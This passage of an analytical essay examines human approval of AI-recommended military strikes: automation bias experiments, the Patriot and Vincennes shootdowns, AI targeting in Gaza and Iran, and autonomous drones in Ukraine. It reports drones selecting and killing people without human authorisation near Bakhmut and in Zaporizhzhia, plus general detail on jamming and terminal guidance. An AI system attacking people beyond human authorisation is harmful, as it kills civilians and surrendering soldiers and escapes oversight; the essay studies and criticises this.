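The fully autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom. Many people therefore seem to endorse a strict principle while moderately approving of a weapon that appears to break it. They may not mean "never" literally. They may also have pictured something like a missile interceptor, because the question described a defence system and did not say whether the "enemy units" were people or machines.

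Jungherr and colleagues also examined which attitudes were associated with support. Moral opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with support for the six uses taken together (a standardised coefficient of −0.02). It was more clearly associated with lower support for the fully autonomous system (−0.17), in an analysis the researchers had not planned. Belief that AI benefits society was much more strongly associated with higher support for that system (0.74). The survey was conducted only once, so it cannot show that any of these attitudes caused the others.

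The sample leaves out countries at the centre of current drone warfare, including Ukraine, Russia and Israel, and represents only people who use the internet. Many respondents also said they could not assess the fully autonomous system; in France, only 674 of 1,000 rated it. The results measure opinion, not whether it is right, and they give little support to either side of the moral argument. They are mildly encouraging for a campaign to prohibit weapons that hunt people. Jungherr and colleagues expect that moral opposition would matter more if the question described an offensive weapon, but they did not test one.

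## Does approving an attack amount to judging it?

A rule that a human must approve each attack prevents mistaken attacks only if the human rejects some of them. An officer who approves everything the software proposes prevents none, even though every attack complies with the rule.

### What an approver needs

Suppose software flags a man on a motorcycle as an enemy courier and recommends a strike. The officer who receives the recommendation needs time to look at the evidence and find out who is near the man. He also needs information from a source other than the software. If his screen shows only a score and the photograph that produced it, he can check whether the score fits the photograph, but not whether the man is a courier.

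The person approving an attack should know how the software tends to go wrong, for instance that it often confuses a courier with a relative who borrows his phone. He must also be free to refuse. According to the Modern War Institute, commanders have an incentive not to, because one who trusts his own expertise and is wrong may look negligent, while one who followed the AI can say he used the most advanced tool available.

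Even with all of this, an officer can judge only what he is shown. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can narrow a commander's options before he knows that anyone has made a choice. He may correctly approve a strike on the courier without learning that the software had discarded a chance to arrest the man.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 civilians in a laboratory, and then 423 online, to act as drone operators. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as enemy or civilian, and had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

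When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58% of their identifications in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first and from 65% to 41% in the second. But they had only a faint memory to rely on, and nobody told them how often the robot was right. They might have deferred just as readily to a human partner, but the experiments did not test this. The results are best read as evidence of how reliable approval is when the approver cannot check anything.

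In an earlier experiment, people could check the advice against evidence of their own. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI switched 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Some of the advice was correct, so these figures measure reliance on the AI rather than error. They suggest that a little knowledge of AI may make people trust it more than no knowledge does.

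Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2% for the public. Cadets switched answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

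This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training made the difference. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years later than the public, and were better at recognising the aircraft in practice rounds. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include trials where the person already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. The number of trials they counted is about what the design would produce if those trials were included.

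The largest military experiment produced the opposite result from the civilian ones. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes the study, which Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross and which appeared as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). The researchers found no automation bias. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. More detailed information closed this gap.

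That is good evidence that soldiers don't trust machines more than they trust colleagues. It is weaker evidence that they judge recommendations well, because a soldier could approve a colleague's recommendations too readily, and a computer's slightly less readily, without examining either.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an Australian experiment in which 81 trainee officers watched short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops. The trainees controlled a remote gun and decided whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those produced by image-recognition software, and some labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference, although a sample this small could miss a modest effect. The trainees had been warned that labels might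 be wrong, and they could see the stranger for themselves. They still made many more mistakes when he carried a camera than when he carried a rifle, and correct labels did not significantly help.

These results conflict less than they seem to. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on explainable AI, found much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did realistic tasks than when online workers judged unfamiliar subjects. The military studies fit that pattern, so trained people who can see the evidence often resist automation bias.

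None of these experiments tested an officer in the tenth hour of approving recommendations from software that has been right all week, which may be the most dangerous situation. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more such errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers might therefore pay less attention to each recommendation as targeting systems improve.

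### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies what the radar detects, and the crew can either control each launch or let the system fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misidentified two friendly jets as enemy missiles and shot them down (*Preventing "Fratricide"*, MIT Technology Review, 2005), killing three airmen.

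The first was a British Tornado, which a battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait shot down on 23 March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry in 2004. The battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic challenge but received no friendly reply, possibly because the aircraft's equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired because they believed a missile was coming for them.

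The crew approved the launch but had little basis for judging it. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked the full picture of air traffic that might have contradicted the computer. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The inquiry also found the criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile too broad, and thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited.

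On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Accounts differ on whether anyone approved the shot. In his book *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre writes that operators saw what looked like a ballistic missile and ordered the launchers made ready, without meaning to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If he is right, the operators supervising the weapon did not understand what their order would do.

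CNAS, a US defence think tank, attributes the two shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures". Horowitz and Kahn mention an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times that coalition forces controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft had to be American or British. A human could have contributed that knowledge. But the computer misidentified the aircraft and the screens showed missiles, which Iraq really was firing, so the operators could not easily see that this knowledge applied.

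### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's air-defence system, Aegis, correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a narrower claim, that Aegis recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a code consistent with a civilian flight but did not identify it as an airliner. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending and transmitting a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

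Fogarty attributed the false reports largely to stress and to an unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack the crew expected. The interface made such errors easier because it gave the aircraft's altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings during a gun battle. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, but reports of a descending fighter continued, and the captain authorised the launch.

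The commander of the *Vincennes* was experienced and free to refuse when he approved the target, and his ship had correct data. His crew misreported that data, whereas those who shot down the Tornado trusted a computer that was wrong. Training people only to distrust machines would therefore be a mistake. The earlier argument that a human veto cannot add misidentifications does not apply here, because the crew supplied the false identification.

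### Targeting in Gaza

Israel has used software called Lavender to identify suspected members of armed groups in Gaza, and another system, the Gospel (or Habsora), to find buildings and other targets. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that four of the Israeli military's digital tools rely on flawed data and rough estimates. It is much less certain how officers reviewed the output.

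The best-known allegations come from Israeli intelligence officers who told +972 Magazine anonymously that Lavender had nominated tens of thousands of people. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a reader on Schneier's blog, gives a figure of more than 37,000 in the early weeks of the war. One officer described himself as a rubber stamp. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike and often confirmed only that the target was male, although they knew that some of the names were wrong.

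According to Responsible Statecraft, the Israeli military said +972 had exaggerated the role of these systems. In a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, the military described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently verify each target. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing the Washington Post, they say the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept.

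The military's rule and the officers' account could both be accurate, since busy officers may not have made the independent checks the rule required. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did without records of individual approvals. The explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer is only partly reassuring, because if the important human decision was to accept anyone above a certain score, commanders had come close to profile approval, whatever officers did afterwards.

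Careful review would also have left the rules on civilian deaths unchanged. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, alleged that the military accepted about 15 civilian deaths to kill one low-level Hamas member, the NZ Herald reported. An officer could verify a name thoroughly and still approve a strike under such a rule.

### Targeting in the war with Iran

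The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Human Rights Watch says US forces reportedly used Project Maven's targeting software, combined with Anthropic's Claude, to identify priority targets and help choose munitions. Senior officials have credited AI with much of the campaign's speed and scale. *How 'Epic Fury' Exposed International Humanitarian Law's Fatal Gap*, an opinion article in The Diplomatic Insight, gives a total of 5,500 targets in eleven days.

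Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, replied to concerns about AI by saying that humans make the final call. His reply did not address how long those people had to decide or what they could check. The public reports contain no equivalent of the 20 seconds per approval alleged in Gaza.

The most serious known error may be a strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The Diplomatic Insight reports that Bellingcat, the New York Times and independent munitions experts attributed the strike to American Tomahawk missiles, and that the US military had neither confirmed nor denied this. Some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for errors in the campaign. Even if the missiles were American, that does not show that software selected the school or that an officer approved the strike too quickly.

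Maven's effect on staffing is better documented. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute said that conventional planning brings together people with varied expertise, which creates built-in checks. Many of the two thousand presumably did routine work, but replacing most of them with software also removes people who might have noticed a mistake. The House defence bill would extend the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons to software that recommends targets, which Clark called a "big change".

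### How many approvals an hour?

Arithmetic can show when a person has too little time to judge an attack. If a proper review requires two minutes to read the recommendation, five to consult a separate source, five to consider who else is nearby, and three to decide and write down a reason, it takes fifteen minutes. A reviewer working without a break could then approve at most four attacks an hour. The real time will vary with the target, but the same calculation applies.

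In Iran, 5,500 targets in eleven days is an average of 500 a day, or about 21 an hour around the clock. The time available for each depends on how many officers were approving strikes at once:

| Officers on duty at once | Approvals per officer per hour | Minutes per approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 28.8 |

If each target took fifteen minutes to review, the campaign would have needed six officers on duty at all times, which takes twelve people working twelve-hour shifts. A large military could easily provide them, so the number of targets alone does not prove that review was nominal. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war, and one approval may have covered several. But the average does not show the busiest hours, and on a day with 1,000 targets, every time in the table would halve.

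The figures alleged in Gaza are much less ambiguous. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name can approve 180 an hour and all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or seventeen twelve-hour shifts. At fifteen minutes each, the same list would take 9,250 hours, or about 770 shifts.

Review becomes nominal when an officer has less time than an essential check takes. If consulting a separate source takes five minutes, an officer who approves more than twelve targets an hour cannot do it for every target. His approvals then add little to what commanders decided when they chose the software and set its threshold. An army in that position should describe its attacks as profile approval and defend them as such.

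Shereshevsky identifies a further problem, the number of lawful targets that AI can find. A traditional process might find a hundred in a year, while an AI system might find fifty a day. Armies have often left lawful targets alone partly because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. Even with enough reviewers to examine every target properly and reject every mistake, an army could cause far more destruction than before.

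### Making approval mean more

#### Limits on workload

An army could cap how many attacks an officer may approve per hour and withhold further recommendations after that. Human Rights Watch asks states to keep the speed and scale of these systems within their users' cognitive capacities. It also argues that an army that chooses a faster method cannot use the resulting lack of time to excuse skipping precautions. That argument is convincing for a planned bombing campaign, but less so for a battery crew that believes a missile is a minute away.

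There is little evidence for any particular cap, because none of the experiments above varied how many decisions people made in an hour. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, with less time or more of the aircraft hidden. They changed both conditions together, so the result does not isolate the effect of time.

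#### An independent second source

The second source should be able to contradict the first, as a drone's live video can contradict a phone record. The software's explanation of its own score cannot do this. In the Israeli experiments, more detail about the intelligence made participants as willing to approve the software's recommendations as those of human officers. That is an improvement if the recommendations are good, but a persuasive explanation could make matters worse if they are bad. Kahn and colleagues cite research which found that simplistic explanations encouraged misplaced trust, and that designs work best when they prompt users to verify the output independently.

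Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. In their own study, participants committed to an answer before the robot spoke, yet most still gave it up when the robot disagreed. Deciding first probably helps only if the officer has good evidence of his own.

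#### Test cases

To find out whether officers catch mistakes, a commander can mix false recommendations into a realistic exercise. An officer who rejects 35 of 50 false targets catches 70% of that kind of error. The exercise must include genuine targets too, since an officer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Airports use a similar method, inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. The method would be dangerous in a live operation, because a test target that an officer wrongly approved might be sent to a weapon.

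Officers also learn from test cases how the software fails, something the Tornado inquiry found the Patriot crew had not been taught. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training, but nobody has shown that practice with false targets reduces errors in combat.

#### Recorded refusals

The number of refusals gives a rough check on whether officers are judging recommendations in real operations. If testing shows that one recommendation in a hundred is wrong, a thousand recommendations should contain about ten mistakes, and an officer who approved all thousand has almost certainly approved some of them. Commanders would need to record the reason for each refusal and make clear that reasonable refusals will not damage an officer's career, since the incentive the Modern War Institute describes favours approval.

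No experiment described here tested whether recording refusals improves decisions. A quota for refusals would be a mistake, because an officer who had to refuse ten attacks in a thousand could pick the ten at random. The number of refusals is more useful as a reason to review an officer's approvals and ask whether he had enough time to make them.

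## Can the limit be kept when communications are jammed and opponents ignore it?

An officer can approve a target only if he can see it and his order can reach the weapon. In Ukraine, jamming often prevents both. Drones now do most of the killing there. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) cites Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, who puts their share of battlefield strikes at 95%, and the Kyiv Independent attributes about 80% of casualties to small explosive drones. If requiring human approval made these weapons useless, neither army would accept the requirement for long.

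### The military case against approval

A jammer broadcasts radio noise on the frequencies that connect a drone to its pilot. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. It describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Ukraine's jammers frequently disrupt its own drones too. Hills and buildings can block the signal even when nobody is jamming it. Flight instructor Roman Svitan told the business news site Komersant Ukrainian that for these reasons an operator often cannot see a distant target, and that software which chooses targets is a natural next step.

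Ukraine is also short of soldiers, and each small attack drone normally needs its own trained pilot. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus" argues in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that autonomy would let one operator strike several targets at once. It would also keep operators further from the front, where a Russian unit called Rubicon hunts them. Fedorov told the news agency RBC-Ukraine in 2025 that he wanted operators to control drones from any city in the country, with autonomy as a later stage.

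Speed is the last part of the case. Can Kasapoglu of the Hudson Institute argues that the advantage goes to the side that is faster to process information, command its forces and strike. CSIS reports that a pilot's signal can lag by two or three seconds, during which a lorry at 80 km/h travels 44 to 67 metres. If the pilot must also wait for a commander's approval, the lorry may be out of sight.

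These are real problems, but software can solve many of them after a human has chosen the target. The hard case is a drone that loses its link before anyone has chosen a target.

### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight, towards a target the pilot has picked. With the VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot flies the drone by video. If jamming disrupts the signal on the way, he switches to a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jammed area. He then looks for a target, confirms it on the screen and locks on, and the software flies the rest of the attack without him. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a similar module that costs about $50 to $100.

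Human approval of a target does not require the link to last until impact. CSIS reports that target-recognition software can lock on from an average of one kilometre away in combat, well outside the range of a portable jammer. At 100 km/h, the drone then crosses the last 300 metres in about eleven seconds, with or without a signal.

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that units can use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since an army needs about eight drones per hit at a 12% success rate and about 1.3 at 75%.

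These are estimates from interviews, and some of the people interviewed sell the technology. CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without guidance, so the software helps them less. A "hit" means the drone comes down within a reasonable distance of the target, which will probably damage a tank or a trench but may miss the tank's weak spot. The figures also do not separate attacks on people from attacks on equipment. Ukraine's defence ministry may be able to produce better figures, since it awards units points for confirmed strikes. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that Fedorov called the results the country's first real, verified battlefield data.

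Early versions of AI targeting were unreliable. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then veered off and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian pilot whose unit had tried AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw" and coped badly with moving vehicles. The technology has since spread quickly. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that short-range drones began to use it on a large scale in 2025. Fixed-wing drones followed in 2026 and that spring began hitting supply convoys in a zone stretching about 150 miles behind the front.

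Searching an area for people is much harder than terminal guidance, because the drone must find and select its targets as well as hit them. Terminal guidance can lose the right target, but a searching drone can also pick a target that a human would have rejected. In April 2026, Euromaidan Press concluded from more than a dozen interviews that no weapon could yet do all of this. A Ukrainian officer said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones still missed many things that people could see, despite training data that included plenty of footage of Russian tanks. Walrus partly disagreed, saying that both sides already had the capability but had not used it widely. He expected adoption to increase within 18 months.

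### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* that autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a single battlefield test about two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which summarises the report, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two soldiers died. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) adds that operators had programmed the drones to fly several kilometres to a designated area and then switch on what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode".

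If this is accurate, humans chose the area but did not select the two men as targets. This would count as profile approval, with a profile so broad that it excluded almost no one. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy's description of the effect: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". A weapon that worked as he describes would also kill a medic or a man trying to surrender.

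The story depends on Kokhanovskyy's word. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially fields no such weapons. Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy wants those rules changed and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, so he has a commercial interest. But a manufacturer also takes some risk by announcing a test that his country's rules appear to forbid.

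The date is also uncertain. SOFX places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023. By mid-2024, when the test reportedly took place, Russian forces were attacking nearby Chasiv Yar. Small Wars Journal does not explain how anyone confirmed the deaths after the drones had cut their communications, or what the other drones hit. Even if every detail is right, it is hard to judge the drones' military value from two deaths without knowing what ten piloted drones would have done on the same ground.

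Svitan describes "Terminator" as software that takes over when a drone loses contact. A pilot might launch a drone with such a fallback intending to choose its target himself, but the enemy could take that choice away by jamming the drone. An army that uses this fallback has in practice given profile approval at launch, whatever the pilot intended.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall nearby and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Ukrainian investigators said Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station, and software on board then chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*,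 *New York Times*). Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

There is good evidence that nobody was piloting the drone. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drones examined had no antennas, and the one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. But a simple drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need antennas or radio signals either. Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage, and Nvidia recognised the model from reporters' photographs. These computers can recognise targets, but they can also be used only to navigate, by comparing the ground below with stored pictures.

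The evidence that the drone acted autonomously therefore comes mainly from the software. Ukrainian officials say that the computer was not encrypted and that its code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. They showed reporters the remains of two similar drones, but Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the fatal one. It is well established that the drone flew without a pilot. It probably also selected its own final target, but the evidence for this comes mostly from one side in the war.

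Even if the investigators' account is correct, the weapon is hard to classify. If the Russian operators had looked at the station and approved an attack on any of its tanks, this would resemble group approval and make the drone semi-autonomous. If they supplied only a location and the category "propane tank", the drone was autonomous. Castellanos-Jankiewicz takes the second view, writing that the operators chose "a target category, not a victim".

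None of these accounts suggests that the drone was looking for people, so a rule against attacking a person without human authorisation would not clearly have covered the attack. The ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature would have covered it, because a petrol station is not a military objective by nature. But humans had already made the worst decision when they sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. A skilled remote pilot with the same orders might have avoided the wall, hit the propane and killed more people.

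### What the limit costs against vehicles and infantry

The limit does little to hinder attacks on equipment. It concerns attacks on people, so an army may still send drones to find tanks and artillery by themselves, even where jamming is total. The army may have other reasons to keep a human involved, such as the risk of hitting decoys or nearby civilians. Supply vehicles are a harder case because civilians drive similar vans and lorries. A human should choose those targets, but Axe's account of the attacks on convoys suggests that terminal guidance makes this practical.

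The limit is probably a greater handicap against infantry than against tanks. A developer called "Jack" told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes much less reliable when a target fills only a few pixels of the camera image. A tank is about 3.5 metres wide and a soldier about half a metre, so the soldier appears as wide as the tank only at a seventh of the distance. A drone that can lock onto a tank from a kilometre away may therefore have to come within about 140 metres of a soldier, which could be inside the range of a portable jammer. This estimate is crude, since a person's height and body heat also help with detection, but it suggests that the pilot needs a working link for longer. The soldier can also break the lock by dropping into a trench.

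How much the army loses by keeping the limit depends on how many drones are cut off before a pilot has chosen a target. In an invented example, it sends 100 drones against infantry and 30 lose contact too early. If half of the other 70 hit their targets, the army scores 35 hits. If the 30 could search alone and a fifth of them succeeded, they would add six. If jamming cut off 80 drones instead, then at the same rates the pilots would score only ten hits and autonomous search would add sixteen. The same rule could therefore be a minor inconvenience on one part of the front and a serious handicap on another.

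Some of those extra hits would be mistakes, including hits on friendly troops. Sources told Euromaidan Press that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, are wary of autonomous weapons, particularly if false identifications lead to friendly fire. Killing soldiers who try to surrender also does military harm. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who said he had seen nothing but drones on the battlefield until he surrendered. If soldiers learn that drones will kill them even if they raise their hands, they have less reason to stop fighting.

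### Other ways to keep a human choice

#### Fibre-optic control

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable that carries video to the pilot and commands back. Radio jamming does not affect this link, so the pilot can choose a target at the last moment. The cable can easily reach 25 kilometres, according to the Pulitzer Center. The Atlantic Council says these drones helped make Ukraine's position in Russia's Kursk region unsustainable. Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles there than Russia did, and withdrew in March 2025.

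ISW reports that both armies turned to fibre-optic drones after difficulties with machine learning in 2024 and early 2025. The cable deals with jamming, but it adds weight and can snag or break. Every drone also still needs a pilot within the cable's reach, or a further link to one, so the cable does not solve the shortage of pilots.

#### Relays and shared pilots

A relay, often a second drone, passes the signal over hills or longer distances. Small Russian drones now fly 30 to 40 kilometres this way, according to the Odessa Journal. But the enemy can shoot down or jam the relay, and CSIS notes that relays are not always available.

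One pilot could also oversee several drones. ISW reports that a Russian industry source claimed Russian forces had tested this in combat, with the operator switching between drones while the others cruised. If a pilot needs 30 seconds to choose each target and every flight lasts ten minutes, he could in theory handle twenty drones that arrive one after another. If all twenty arrive together, the last one must wait nine and a half minutes, and its battery may run out before then. Thirty seconds may be enough to recognise a soldier firing a machine gun, but it is much too short to judge whether a figure walking near a village is a combatant.

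#### Selection before launch

An operator can choose a target from a scout drone's video, load its picture and position into an attack drone, and send that drone without a communications link. This works well for a gun that stays in place but badly for a person, because a drone flying at 100 km/h takes nine minutes to cover 15 kilometres, and in that time he may leave and another man may take his place. The same problem arises when an operator approves soldiers in a trench as a group.

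These methods leave a gap where infantry are moving, jamming covers a wide area, and the target is beyond the reach of a cable.

### Does restraint only help the opponent?

Gerald Mako of Cambridge University argues in Small Wars Journal that once one side fields swarms that attack without human approval, the other will feel compelled to automate its own defences. Many people conclude that restraint is pointless, because an army that kept to the limit would lose soldiers while an unscrupulous enemy ignored it.

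The war so far gives this conclusion only limited support. Ukraine officially keeps humans in charge of the decision to attack, yet the Kyiv Independent reports that Russian advances have largely stalled in 2026 and that Ukrainian drones are inflicting heavy losses on advancing infantry. In Kursk, Russia gained one of its clearest advantages with drones that a human pilots all the way to the target. But neither army has yet faced large numbers of drones that can reliably hunt people, so we cannot tell from this war how an army that kept the limit would do against them.

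Copying an opponent's weapon is also not always the best response. If Russia sent autonomous drones against Ukrainian infantry, Ukraine would need interceptors, decoys and better cover, because sending its own autonomous drones against Russian infantry would not stop the Russian drones already on their way. Such attacks might still help in a war of attrition, where an army that loses soldiers much faster than its enemy will eventually run out of them. The argument that the limit puts an army at a disadvantage is therefore strongest for a small army that faces heavy jamming and a larger enemy, which is roughly Ukraine's position.

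### Reciprocity and the landmine treaty

If both sides used autonomous weapons to hunt infantry, both would lose more soldiers and neither would necessarily gain an advantage. Each therefore has a reason to hold back if it expects the other to do so, but breaches are hard to detect. Suppose an army gains 5 units by secretly breaking the limit, but loses 20 if the enemy finds out and does the same. On average, the army benefits from cheating only if the chance of discovery is below 25%. If the gain were only 1, any chance above 5% would deter it. Cables, relays and terminal guidance can therefore make an agreement more stable by reducing the gain from cheating.

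The chance of discovery may well be low. A drone leaves much the same crater whether it or its pilot chose the target. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned what they did because someone had left the computer unencrypted, and a more careful army would encrypt it. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers already encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it.

A ban on landmines is easier to check because mines can be counted. The 1997 treaty requires its members to destroy their stockpiles of anti-personnel mines and report on their progress. Members also promised not to use these mines even against an enemy that did, although Russia never joined the treaty. For most of them, this promise was easy to make because they did not expect an invasion.

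Keeping the ban on anti-personnel mines became harder after 2022. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the treaty, and Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, attributes the recent European withdrawals to Russian threats. This partly supports the argument that a limit puts the states that keep it at a disadvantage, because governments abandoned a humanitarian limit once they thought it might help a neighbour that ignored it. But they acted out of fear of attack, and their decisions do not prove that mines would protect them. More than 160 states remain members, though few of them have as much reason to fear Russia.

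A state that withdraws from the treaty remains bound by it for six months, and if the state is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine, a member at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. A treaty on autonomous weapons could copy the withdrawal rule, but Ukraine's conduct suggests that the rule would not restrain a government that believes its survival is at stake.

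An agreement without verification would therefore be most reliable where each army has its own reasons to keep it. Ukraine has an unusually strong reason, because many of its citizens still live in towns that Russia occupies. A Ukrainian drone that mistook a civilian for a soldier there would probably kill one of the people its army is fighting to protect.

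## When may a defensive weapon fire without approval for each shot?

Many supporters of human authorisation accept that a weapon may shoot down incoming missiles and drones without an operator's approval for each one. Ukraine may have good reason to choose carefully which people its drones attack, but it has no reason to spare the missiles and drones that Russia sends, because nobody is on board. Even Human Rights Watch, which wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, wrote in its review of the Pentagon's directive that an exception for local defence "may be legitimate".

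This permission is called defensive autonomy. A rule against unauthorised attacks on people does not strictly need an exception for interceptors, because they target missiles rather than people. The limits of the permission still matter because an interceptor can hit a crewed aircraft by mistake, its shells can land on bystanders, and an army can describe almost any weapon as defensive.

### Why missile and drone defence is the usual exception

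*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces automatic air defence to the Mark 56, which American engineers developed during the Second World War. By 2017 at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* notes that weapons triggered by sensors have mostly been defensive, often installed in one place near their operator, with a fixed target profile.

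Most of the reasons for an absolute limit on attacking people don't apply to shooting down missiles. A missile has no dignity to violate, cannot surrender, and remains a military objective until it is destroyed. A gun that fires only at fast objects heading for a ship would also be of little use to a ruler who wanted to shoot demonstrators.

People can also die when a defensive weapon doesn't fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby because the crew expected no attack.

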